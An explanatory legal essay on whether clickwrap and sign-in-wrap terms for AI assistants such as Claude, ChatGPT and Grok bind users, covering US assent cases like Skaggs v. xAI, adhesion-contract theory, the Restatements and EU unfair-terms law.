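# Can clickwrap terms define what users may expect from an AI assistant?

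## What are clickwrap terms, and what do they say about an AI assistant?

Clickwrap terms are terms that a person accepts online by a separate act, such as ticking a box marked "I agree". Companies that run AI assistants use them, or something close to them, when new users sign up. An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions, writes text and, increasingly, carries out tasks for people. The terms come with a privacy policy and a list of forbidden uses, and almost nobody reads any of these texts. Companies and some courts still treat them as settling what a user could expect on three matters: whether the company may train its models (the software that produces the answers) on the user's conversations, who else may see those conversations, and how the assistant will behave.

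*Getting Started with Claude.ai for Data Science*, a guide for students from AU Data Science, explains how to sign up for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The student clicks "Sign up", continues with a Google account or an email address, follows a link in a verification email and enters a name. The next line of the guide is about accepting the Terms of Service and Privacy Policy. Lazyweb, an archive of app screens, has an example of a similar step on an AI assistant's welcome screen. The user types a full name and a nickname, then sets switches to agree to the Terms of Service, a Usage Policy and a Privacy Policy before continuing. The next screen has notices about acceptable use and about monitoring of conversations for abuse, and a button marked "Acknowledge & Continue".

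### What each document does

The terms of service are the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover who may hold an account, how subscriptions renew, who owns the answers, and how much the company could owe a user. That amount is capped at $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater, so the cap for a student on the free plan is $100. The equivalent contract for ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), has a similar cap. It also bars class actions and requires most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. A user can refuse arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of opening the account. Both contracts cover free and paid plans for individuals. Organisations on business plans get separate terms.

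The usage policy sets rules for the user. Anthropic makes its policy part of the contract, and OpenAI requires users to comply with its own. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbids using the service for weapons development and fraud, but also for academic dishonesty, political campaigning and "unsolicited safety testing". Users who break the rules may lose access. OpenAI describes the policies as one way to "set clear expectations for the use of our products", and these are mostly the company's expectations of its users.

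A privacy policy, by contrast, describes what personal data a company collects, how it uses the data and with whom it shares them. OpenAI states in its terms that the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", but calls it an important document that users should read. Anthropic made a similar distinction on its sign-up page of February 2025, where people who continued would "agree to" the terms and the usage policy but only "acknowledge" the privacy policy. A company that cites its privacy policy as proof that a user agreed to something therefore has to explain how a document outside the contract binds that user. A user who wants to enforce the policy as a contractual promise faces the same difficulty.

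OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features and override the main contract wherever the two conflict. The index page, OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, lists 38 items, some of which an ordinary user can skip, such as the UK tax strategy. Working out which documents bind a user takes some effort even for researchers. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the consumer terms of six assistants (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) from the perspective of an EU user. They included a linked document only if the company had clearly made it part of the terms, which excluded OpenAI's privacy policy, and they still had 21 documents to read.

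### Kinds of online agreement

Lawyers sort online agreements by what a person does to accept them. They call acceptance "assent", meaning words or conduct that the law treats as agreement, whether or not the person read the terms. The switches on the welcome screen that Lazyweb archived are clickwrap, because setting them is a separate act whose only purpose is to agree.

In a sign-in wrap, the company links its terms near a sign-up button, with a notice that signing up accepts them, and users don't agree to the terms separately. Claude's sign-up page of February 2025 worked this way. Its notice began "By continuing, you agree to Anthropic's Consumer Terms and Usage Policy", and the same click accepted the terms and opened the account.

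Browsewrap requires the least from the user. A company posts its terms behind a link and claims that anyone who uses the site has accepted them. Typically, a shop or news site has a "Terms of Use" link in its footer, and the terms include a clause that continued use counts as assent. According to Class Action's legal blog post *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, most websites still do this because every extra click puts some visitors off. The post also describes scrollwrap, which is like clickwrap but stricter because the user must scroll through the full terms to reach the button.

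Real screens do not always fit one of these types. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that people can use ChatGPT without an account by typing into the box. A line at the bottom of that page reads, in Class Action's transcription, "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms", and adds that the user has read the privacy policy. The blog classes this as a variation on the sign-in wrap but argues that in practice it gives no better notice than browsewrap, since a visitor can send a question without looking at the bottom of the page. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover both people who expressly accept the terms and people who just start using ChatGPT, because a contract forms when a person confirms acceptance "or when you otherwise use the Services".

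The type of agreement matters because judges enforce clickwrap more readily than browsewrap and sometimes reject notices that fall between the two. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected such a notice in a case about the security-hardware seller SimpliSafe, and a federal judge in California rejected one for the chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026).

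A contract of adhesion is a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse whole. Clickwrap agreements with consumers are nearly always contracts of adhesion. OpenAI's terms are an example. The company gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, and all other changes take effect when it posts them. A user who disagrees "must stop using our Services". The contract offers a few choices, such as the arbitration form and a way to opt out of training, but OpenAI wrote those too, and users can't propose others.

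### Training, disclosure and behaviour

Anthropic's contract is more explicit about training than OpenAI's. It lets the company use what people type and what Claude answers to improve its products, and it lists "training our models" among the permitted uses unless the user turns this off in the account settings (an opt-out default). After a user opts out, Anthropic still trains on conversations that its systems or staff flag for safety review and on those the user has rated with a thumbs up or down. OpenAI's contract permits the company to use content to "develop, and improve our Services", and training comes up only in the next clause, on how to opt out of it. The contract doesn't name training as an example of improvement, but OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) does. For people without an account, the browser stores the training setting, so OpenAI advises them to check it again after clearing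 their data or changing device.

OpenAI covers disclosure to others mostly in its privacy policy, which is not part of its contract with users. The policy applies to personal data, including prompts and uploaded files. It lists recipients including vendors, affiliated companies and marketing partners, though marketing partners who are not also service providers get only "limited information". OpenAI may also share data, in compliance with the law, with government authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties for several reasons, including "if we determine, in our sole discretion, that there is a violation". The violation can be of the law or only of OpenAI's own terms and policies.

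The contract terms about the assistant's behaviour are mostly warnings. Anthropic defines "Actions" as things Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software, and has the user agree that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended." The user is still responsible for them. This is normal for the industry. Pandit and colleagues found no assurance of accuracy, performance or stability in any of the six sets of terms, and no clear description of the service's features, even for paying users. Developers publish fuller accounts of how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, but these are separate from the sign-up process, and the Model Spec is not among the 38 items in OpenAI's index of terms and policies.

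### Two senses of "expect"

The word "expect" has two meanings that are easily confused. A predictive expectation is what a user thinks will happen, while a normative expectation is what a user is entitled to have happen. Someone who expects rain is making a forecast. Someone who expects a friend to repay a loan may also be making a forecast, but is claiming that the friend owes the money, and that claim holds even if the friend is known for not repaying debts.

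A published text can change what people predict without changing what they are entitled to. Suppose a landlord posts a notice in the hallway saying he will enter the flats whenever he likes. Tenants who read it will now predict his visits, but they have as much right to keep him out as they did before. Similarly, someone who has studied OpenAI's privacy policy can predict that some information will reach marketing partners, but that doesn't settle whether the company is entitled to send it.

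The usual argument from terms of service has two weak steps. The argument is that because the company disclosed a practice, the user could have known about it, and so expected it or should have, and therefore has no ground for complaint. The step from "could have known" to "expected" is a factual claim about what people read and believe, which evidence can show to be false. The last step goes from what users predict a company will do to what they are entitled to. That step holds only if the user never had the entitlement or gave it up by agreeing to the terms. Agreeing gives it up only if the assent was valid and the law lets people sign that particular entitlement away.

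Terms can sometimes change what a user is owed, since contracts exist to change what people owe each other. A user who understands the training setting and leaves it on to help improve the model has no obvious grievance when the company trains on the conversation. Pandit and colleagues, who are critical of the terms they studied, also observe that consumer protection laws still "rely on the terms to dictate expectations" about quality and responsibility.

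The harder cases involve users who never knowingly made such a choice, or who made it under an earlier text. In February 2025, the Claude sign-up page advertised "Privacy-first AI that helps you create in confidence". A person who joined because of that line has since seen five sets of changes to the privacy policy, summarised in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The autumn 2025 changes introduced the use of consumer chats to improve Claude. According to the summary, this happens "if you choose to allow us to", but under the contract it happens unless the user opts out. Each notice helped that person predict what Anthropic would do. If notices also determined what the person was entitled to, the company could reduce its users' entitlements by editing a web page.

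Several bodies of law make a person's reasonable expectations a test, or part of one:

- In US contract law, some judges will not enforce a standard term if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal on learning that the term was there.
- Under attorney-client privilege, the US rule protecting confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain legal advice, judges look at whether the client meant the communication to stay confidential and could reasonably believe that it would.
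- In US constitutional search law, since *Katz v. United States* (1967), judges have asked whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.
- EU data protection law requires a company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" instead of consent to consider what people could reasonably expect when and where it collected their data.
- EU consumer law holds a digital service to the qualities that consumers may reasonably expect of services of its type, and separately lets judges strike out an unfair term, meaning a non-negotiated term that, contrary to good faith, significantly unbalances the parties' rights against the consumer.

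These tests differ in whose view counts and in which sense of "expect" they use. The contract test depends on what the company had reason to believe about its customers. The search test uses both senses, since it covers whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society considers that expectation reasonable. The data protection test is closer to what people predict will happen. So a ruling that a privacy policy defeated a claim of privilege does not decide whether the same policy makes it lawful to train on the same conversation.

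## When does clicking or signing up bind a user to the terms?

In the United States, state contract law governs whether a user validly agreed to terms. The question usually comes up before the court considers what the company did. A user sues, the company invokes a clause sending disputes to arbitration or to a court of its choice, and the user replies that there is no contract. A judge then decides, largely from screenshots, whether a contract exists.

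### The two-part test

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over a fitness subscription, the Ninth Circuit set out the test for sign-in wraps under California law. The company must prove that its website gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms and that the user then did something that unambiguously showed assent.

Judges first ask whether a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen the notice of the terms. They look at its size, colour and position, and at whether a link is recognisable as a link. They also consider the type of transaction, because people who open an account for regular use have more reason to look for terms than people who buy something once or start a free trial. A user who actually knew of the terms can't avoid them by arguing that the layout was poor.

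Under the second part of the test, a click counts as assent only if the page states that it will. A "Continue" button passes if the text beside it reads "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms". It may fail if the text reads only "I agree to the Terms", because nothing on the page connects agreeing with pressing the button.

Ticking a box marked "I agree" normally satisfies both parts, so judges readily enforce clickwrap. Most litigation is about sign-in wraps.

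### What *Chabolla* added

Katherine Chabolla bought a discounted first month of classes from ClassPass in January 2020. The company paused its charges when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed them about a year later, and she sued. When she signed up, she had gone through three screens, each with a notice of the terms in small grey type with blue links. On the first, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone who had just typed an email address and clicked "Continue" had no reason to look. On the second, the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the only button was "Continue". On the third, "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button marked "Redeem now".

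Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges found no contract. They took much of their test from earlier cases but applied it more strictly. They let a mismatch between the notice and the button defeat the agreement, and they refused to combine a notice on one screen with a click on another. "[T]hree faulty notices do not equal a proper one", the majority wrote. Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, pointed out that the same court had accepted a similar mismatch a year earlier. He warned that companies could no longer predict which designs would pass and would retreat to the "only safe harbors", clickwrap and scrollwrap.

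The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result seven weeks later in a case against the question-and-answer site JustAnswer. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one judge on that panel urged the court to revisit its earlier opinions. The court has kept to them so far. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), one of the failed notices told users they agreed by "submitting this number", but the button beside it read "Next".

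### Other circuits

Federal judges apply state contract law, so the test varies by state. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, considered a video service whose subscription page had two large red buttons with a small grey link to the terms underneath. Florida law recognises only clickwrap and browsewrap, and both sides treated the page as browsewrap. Florida courts will enforce a browsewrap if the customer knew the terms or if the link was conspicuous enough to prompt a prudent person to look. California separately requires a statement that clicking means agreeing, but in Florida such a statement is just one relevant feature of the page.

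The majority ruled against Zeus because of the link's size, colour and position. It also faulted the company for not mentioning arbitration near the buttons, which the judges in Chabolla's case had not required ClassPass to do. The dissenting judge found the link central, underlined and hard to miss.

Even judges applying the same state's law can differ. The law firm Proskauer compares *Tejon* with *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit applied California law and held a man to a mortgage-referral site's terms. The notices, which had blue links, were directly below the buttons he clicked. The judges called visibility a "close" question and counted the repeated notice on a second screen in the company's favor. In an earlier case, ClassPass got no such credit for showing notices on three screens.

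### Grok's two screens

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, opened an account with the chatbot Grok in September 2025. In May 2026 he sued the company behind it, xAI, alleging that it had disclosed users' private information to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms of service required. Skaggs argued only that he had never received notice of this clause, not that it was unfair. Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed with him on 13 August 2026, PPC Land reported.

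Grok's sign-up page was black, with a large white heading, "Create your account". Four buttons below the heading let users sign up with X, email, Apple or Google, and a line under the buttons read "Already have an account? Sign in". A line of grey text at the very bottom, separated from the rest by empty space, read "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy." The names of the two documents were white and underlined.

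xAI described this as "a prominent banner" directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman replied that a new user picks one button, after which the other three are superfluous. Even a user who picks the lowest one next comes to a line for people who already have accounts, and would probably stop reading there. xAI also relied on the contrast between white links and a black background. The judge was more interested in the contrast between the links and the grey words next to them, which was slight. The heading was white too, and nobody could click on that, so the colour didn't identify a link. The only colourful thing on the page was Google's logo.

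xAI had a second argument, that Skaggs agreed again every time he typed a question. The chat screen had its own notice, "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this browsewrap. Freeman disagreed, because a visitor who sends no message has agreed to nothing, and classed it as a sign-in wrap. It still failed. The box for typing questions was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing between them to draw the eye down. These links were not underlined at all. ChatGPT's home page has an almost identical sentence for people without accounts, but Freeman's ruling depended on Grok's layout and doesn't settle whether OpenAI's version works.

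xAI did win on the type of transaction. Nobody needs an account to use Grok, yet Skaggs opened one and used it repeatedly for questions about his finances, health and business. Freeman thought that such a user should expect "some sort of continuing relationship" with terms attached. This predictive expectation may make a prudent person more alert to a notice, but it doesn't reveal where the terms are or which act accepts them, so xAI still had to provide a conspicuous notice. The Ninth Circuit judges took the same view later that month in the SimpliSafe case, where they wrote that a continuing relationship could not overcome "fatal design flaws".

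xAI also cited five earlier rulings involving its own terms or those of related companies. Freeman distinguished all five, two of them because the plaintiffs had admitted seeing the terms. A user who opens the link and reads is therefore easier to bind than one who never looks.

Freeman decided only where the case would be heard, and the privacy claims are still undecided. But her reasoning applies beyond the Texas clause. If neither screen formed a contract with Skaggs, xAI would have the same difficulty holding him to any other term.

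### *Rose*, and the question of appeal

Ten weeks later Judge Noël Wise, in the same federal district, ruled on the same sign-up page in *Rose v. X.AI*. Devin Rose had opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 in July for a month of SuperGrok. He alleges that the subscription renewed without clear warning, that he could not cancel, and that xAI charged him for three more months. xAI asked for arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), Wise found Freeman's visual analysis persuasive and adopted it. Rose "had no reason to continue reading" after he chose "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons.

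xAI argued that an uncluttered page draws attention to whatever is on it. Wise accepted that it can, but noted that in the cases xAI cited, users had also had to acknowledge the terms explicitly. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, doubts that those precedents are as decisive as Wise suggested. He also sees a flaw that the judge did not expressly address. The notice refers to "continuing", while the buttons are labelled "Sign up with", a mismatch of the kind that counted against ClassPass.

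xAI can appeal the *Rose* order without waiting for the case to end, because federal arbitration law allows an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to compel arbitration. ClassPass reached the Ninth Circuit that way. In the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman expected the *Skaggs* ruling to face an appeal too. Both are trial-court orders, so other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

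The company, now called SpaceXSI, still treats anyone who accesses or uses the service as having accepted its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 October. The terms also provide for arbitration if the Texas clause is unenforceable. Because this fallback is part of the same terms, it doesn't help the company against a user who never agreed to them.

### Screens that did bind users

In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, a May 2026 Pennsylvania case that Proskauer also describes, three users of a financial app had clicked "Continue" on a 2019 screen that linked to the terms without explaining what would count as accepting them. The judge held that this click bound none of them. In 2025, two of the three saw a new screen that displayed the current terms, with a notice that clicking "I agree" meant accepting them. Both clicked, and the judge put their claims on hold for arbitration, although the lawsuit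 had begun before they clicked. The third user's claims went ahead, and Cleo has appealed that part of the ruling.

A company can bind users to its terms without an "I agree" button if the notice beside its sign-up button is clear. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a California case about children's data on a gaming platform, the notice began "By clicking Sign Up, you are agreeing to the Terms of Use" and mentioned the arbitration clause. The wording matched the button, and the links were directly below it. The National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026) reports that the judge enforced the clause.

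Other rulings enforcing terms are harder to reconcile with the Grok rulings. In *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs LLC* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California, the same district as Freeman and Wise, sent a user of the Balance app to arbitration based on a grey sentence at the bottom of a sign-up screen. A week before *Rose*, a New York judge enforced the terms of the social network X against a man who had clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman questions whether clicking "Got It" accepts anything, and notes that the man had no lawyer.

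A tick-box does not guarantee that the terms are enforceable either. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause against tenants who had ticked a box to pay their rent online. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog explains that the company could change the terms at any time without notice, so its own promise to arbitrate was worthless. Separate rules limit what a valid contract may contain.

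### Users under 18

In these rulings on notices and buttons, courts mostly assume the user is an adult. US law generally lets people under 18 cancel ("disaffirm") a contract and escape its obligations, while the adult on the other side stays bound unless the minor cancels. The law puts this risk on the adult or company because young people may lack the experience to judge a bargain. A company that runs an AI assistant could therefore be unable to hold a 15-year-old to its terms, even if its sign-up page is faultless.

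A minor's right to disaffirm a contract has limits. According to the National Law Review, the judge in *Garcia v. Roblox* held that one child had not effectively disaffirmed the contract while she continued to use the platform after suing. A minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract and reject its duties. The judge also thought it fair to bind her because her parents, whom the terms clearly bound, had created and supervised the accounts. Neither reason applies to a teenager who opens a chatbot account alone and stops using it before going to court.

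### Noticing and understanding

Whether terms bind a user depends on whether the user could have noticed them, not on whether the user understood them. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Upholds Instagram's TOS* describes a case in which the group Feds for Freedom told a court that it had not read Instagram's terms, and the judge enforced them anyway. If not reading the terms were an excuse, people could escape almost any standard contract, and companies could not rely on their terms.

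Judges also tend to decide without evidence what people would notice. In *Tejon*, two judges thought a prudent user would miss the link, and the third thought a prudent user would see it. Neither side had empirical support, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, although researchers could test the question by showing the page to users.

A ruling that a user assented is therefore not evidence that the user knew or expected what the terms describe. Skaggs kept his case in California because of the grey type and empty space on xAI's sign-up page. If xAI had put a tick-box above its sign-up buttons, he would probably have lost on that point, even if he had read no more of the terms.

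## What can a take-it-or-leave-it contract decide for the person who accepts it?

If a company's sign-up page passes the tests for notice and assent, the user has normally accepted the whole linked document, including clauses nobody would expect. Legal scholars have argued since at least the 1940s about how much that acceptance should count. Judges in the United States and Europe can refuse to enforce a term despite a valid click, but American judges seldom do.

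### Private lawmaking and blanket assent

In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), the law professor Friedrich Kessler argued that lawyers were applying ideas about bargaining to documents that nobody had bargained over. Freedom of contract suited traders of similar strength who could haggle or go elsewhere. A customer facing a large firm's standard form often can't do either, because the firm has a monopoly or its competitors all use the same clauses. The firm is then in effect making law for its customers. Kessler accepted that standard forms cut costs and did not want to abolish them, but he wanted judges to work out what the weaker party could legitimately expect from a business of that kind and how far the firm had fallen short. This expectation is normative, meaning that it concerns what customers are entitled to, so a firm could not lower it just by redrafting the form.

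Buyers usually know roughly what they are getting and what it costs, and little else. Macneil (1984), in a lecture on commercial law, thought that no one could honestly tell customers to read long consumer documents before agreeing to them.

Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for commercial transactions, based a compromise on that fact in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He thought that customers specifically assent to a few "dickered" (bargained) terms and to the general type of transaction. They give only blanket assent to the rest of the form, and that assent covers terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and that leave the bargained terms intact. *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995) quotes him as writing that unread fine print "has no business to cut under" the reasonable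 meaning of what the parties really agreed. A person who opens a free account with an AI assistant has bargained over nothing and knows only the type of transaction. Nearly everything in the contract therefore rests on blanket assent, and a judge following Llewellyn would have to decide what is unreasonable in a chatbot's terms.

Todd Rakoff, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1983, reprinted in 1995) that courts should enforce the terms customers typically shop for, such as price, and presume the rest of a standard form unenforceable unless the firm can justify departing from the rules that would otherwise apply. He explained standard forms partly by the needs of the firms that write them. A form stabilises a firm's dealings with the market, and it suits a hierarchy divided into departments, where head office does not want sales staff changing the terms. These are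 good reasons for a firm to have a form, but Rakoff did not think they justified enforcing everything in it against customers. American courts have not adopted his presumption.

### The case for enforcing the form

Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the best-known defence of standard terms in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database on compact discs. It sold the database to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. A licence inside the box limited the consumer version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

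The trial judge held that terms sealed inside a box could not bind a buyer. Easterbrook and his colleagues on the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. The outside of the box mentioned the licence. The software displayed the licence terms and would not run until the user accepted them, and a buyer who disliked them could return the package for a refund.

Easterbrook treated terms as features of the product. No judge would order ProCD to include 3,100 directories because a buyer wanted more than 3,000, and he saw no better reason to rewrite the licence. If judges improved the terms for Zeidenberg, sellers might raise prices and leave consumers as a whole worse off. The licence's restriction kept the consumer price down. With a single price for everybody, ProCD would have had to charge well over $150, and someone who valued the listings at $200 might have lost the chance to buy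 them. Easterbrook relied on "competition among vendors, not judicial revision of a package's contents" to protect consumers, but he left judges the power to reject unconscionable terms.

Most courts have followed him on terms that arrive after payment. Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler (2025) report in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* that they collected the decisions expecting a split but found a "commanding, and growing, majority" in favour of enforcement, as long as buyers knew that terms were coming and could withdraw.

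The argument from competition is weaker for terms that buyers never consider, because a seller gains few customers by improving a clause that hardly any of them know about. By contrast, a restriction on commercial use matters to anyone planning to resell the data, and Zeidenberg saw it on his screen. The packaging is also a problem for Easterbrook's account. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg in Context*, Zeidenberg's interviewer reads from a box he had bought, which offered "unlimited access and unlimited use" of 80 million listings. The line about the enclosed licence was at the very bottom, in smaller type. Llewellyn would have asked whether that licence undercut the offer.

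### Section 211 and the terms a customer would refuse

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, summaries of US case law that judges may choose to follow. Section 211 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is close to Llewellyn's compromise. Under it, a person who signs a standard form, or otherwise assents to it, adopts all its terms, even those they haven't read. Judges interpret the form the same way for everyone in a similar position, whatever each person knew about it.

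Under the exception in subsection 3, a term is not part of the agreement if the company had "reason to believe" that the customer would have refused the deal had they known about the term. According to the official comments, a judge may infer this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, if it removes the substance of something the parties expressly agreed to, or if it defeats the main purpose of the transaction. The inference is stronger if the customer never had a chance to read the term.

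The idea comes largely from insurance disputes. In *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975), the Iowa Supreme Court considered a burglary policy that paid out only if the burglars left visible marks on the outside of the building. These burglars had damaged only an inside door. The judges, drawing partly on an early draft of section 211, made the insurer pay, because a business that buys burglary cover does not expect to lose it when a skilled burglar leaves no marks outside. The Arizona Supreme Court used similar reasoning outside insurance in *Broemmer v. Abortion Services of Phoenix* (1992), when it refused to hold a patient to an arbitration agreement that a clinic had handed her with its other forms.

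Rulings like the Arizona one are rare. Zacks (2016), in *The Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 211*, calls the section "a disappointment". He found that judges seldom cite it in disputes over standard forms, that it seldom helps the customer when they do, and that they are especially reluctant to apply it to online consumer contracts. He partly blames the wording, which requires the customer to show that the company had reason to expect customers to refuse the whole deal because of the clause. Many people who dislike a clause would still want the product. But Zacks gives more weight to judges' general reluctance to interfere with standard consumer contracts under any doctrine. He suggests that evidence of how consumers perceive these contracts might change judges' attitude.

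### Unconscionability

Judges can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which usually requires unfairness in both how the contract was made and what the term says. Procedural unconscionability covers hidden terms, pressure and the lack of a meaningful choice. Substantive unconscionability means the term itself is far too one-sided. In California and some other states, the more unfair the process was, the less one-sided the term has to be, and vice versa, but some of each kind of unfairness must be present.

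The process requirement exists because people sometimes knowingly accept poor terms for a low price. Bar-Gill and colleagues give the example of a gym that charges a lower monthly fee to members who commit for a long period and agree to pay a penalty if they leave early. Members who quit may resent the penalty, but most understood the trade when they signed up, so the penalty is not procedurally unconscionable. An arbitration clause, by contrast, is complicated and concerns disputes that few people foresee, and hardly anyone thinks about it when choosing a gym.

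Judges are reluctant in practice to find terms unconscionable, as McCoy (2025) points out in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*. The US Supreme Court has also restricted the doctrine's use in challenges to arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), it upheld clauses that force customers to arbitrate individually and give up class actions.

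Bar-Gill and colleagues think these restrictions explain why so many recent opinions are about font sizes and colours. In their view, judges who can no longer strike down an arbitration clause as unfair rule instead that the customer had inadequate notice of it. That would fit how much attention the Grok judges paid to grey type, although neither gave it as a reason. Bar-Gill and colleagues don't expect these rulings to protect customers for long, because companies can fix a screen cheaply, and the prominent notice will then make it harder for a customer to claim unfair surprise.

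An arbitration clause also affects who decides disputes over the contract's other terms. A ChatGPT user who did not opt out of arbitration and thinks another term is unconscionable will probably have to convince an arbitrator that it is.

### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

The ALI published a separate *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* in 2024, after twelve years of work. Its drafters, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, believed that notices do consumers little good because nobody reads the terms, and they wanted judges to check the terms for unfairness and deception. Under their early drafts, judges would have left "salient" terms to competition and examined only the others. A term is salient if it affects the buying decisions of a substantial number of consumers, as the price usually does.

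McCoy, who advised on the project, describes how this plan failed. Consumer groups and state attorneys general objected that no court used salience as a test, that proving it would require expensive expert evidence, and that companies can exploit people even through terms they notice. Business groups disliked the drafts for other reasons. At the ALI's 2019 meeting, members argued until time ran out and approved only the definitions. They approved a compromise in 2022.

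The final text keeps the rule that standard terms bind a consumer who assents to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. The company must prove both. If notice was inadequate, the contract survives without the unadopted terms, but the consumer may keep any that help them. Weise (2025), in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the “Totality of the Circumstances”*, explains that judges assess notice by looking at all the circumstances, including what ordinary consumers do and expect in that kind of transaction. Labels such as clickwrap and browsewrap don't settle whether notice was reasonable. Weise sits on the ALI's council and helped broker the compromise.

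The drafters made larger changes to the rules that apply after terms are adopted. Judges are to presume that standard terms are procedurally unconscionable, because most such terms play no part in consumers' decisions. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance with survey evidence that people took the term into account. Even if the presumption stands, the consumer still has to show that the term is substantively unfair.

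The new Restatement also leaves section 211(3) available to consumers and adds a rule that judges interpret standard terms to give effect to the consumer's reasonable expectations. McCoy thinks this rule "opens the door" to arguing that an unexpected term never became part of the contract. But its wording covers only interpretation, and a comment that Weise reproduces distinguishes interpretation from enforceability. Another comment extends the protection to the legal effect of terms whose meaning is clear. The case for that protection is strongest where the company's own promises created the expectation, so a user who can point to an advertisement is better placed than one with only a general sense of how a chatbot should treat conversations.

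The text also treats it as deceptive to advertise a feature and take it back in the fine print, and a judge may refuse to enforce the offending term or the whole contract. A company that changes its terms must notify users and give them a reasonable chance to reject the change and keep the old terms, although the original contract may instead offer them a fair way to leave. The company must propose the change in good faith. The change must also be fair in light of circumstances neither side anticipated, and it must not undermine a promise that was part of the original bargain.

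Keeping a privacy policy outside the contract may not stop a judge from treating it as contractual. In the cases the drafters collected, judges who addressed the question were seven times more likely to treat privacy policies as contractual than not. A critic who counted the cases again got a ratio of four to one. But the drafters' finding applies to policies with "contractual features", and OpenAI's terms expressly exclude its privacy policy from the contract. If a judge treated such a policy as a contract anyway, a user could enforce its promises but would also be bound by what it permits the company to do.

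Like the old Restatement, the new one isn't binding, but Bar-Gill and colleagues report that judges in several states have begun to cite it. McCoy doubts that it will bring injured consumers much relief, because it makes contracts easy to enter and many people still can't get their case before a judge.

### The European approach

EU law has a more direct test of a contract's content. *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) requires member states to protect consumers from unfair terms. It covers people acting outside their trade or profession, so a freelancer who uses an assistant for client work may not be covered. A company cannot avoid the directive by choosing the law of a non-EU country if the contract has a close connection with the EU.

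Written terms must be in "plain, intelligible language", which means more than being grammatically clear. If the meaning is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer applies. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a lawyer's contract that gave only an hourly rate for the cost. As the summary on vLex notes, the judges recognised that lawyers often cannot predict how many hours a case will take. They still required enough information for a client to judge the likely financial consequences, such as an estimate or regular bills.

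A non-negotiated term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it significantly unbalances the parties' rights against the consumer. A term counts as non-negotiated if the company drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. Consumers therefore don't have to prove separately that the contracting process was defective, whereas most US states require this for unconscionability. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract remains in force if it can work without that term. Consumer organisations can also challenge terms in general use before any customer has been harmed.

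The EU judges explained how to apply this test in *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. To assess imbalance, a national court compares the consumer's position under the term with what it would be under national law without the term. To assess good faith, the court considers whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The comparison with background law resembles Rakoff's proposal. The good faith question resembles section 211(3) but is easier on the consumer, who only has to be someone who would have resisted the term in a negotiation, whereas section 211(3) requires someone who would have given up the whole deal.

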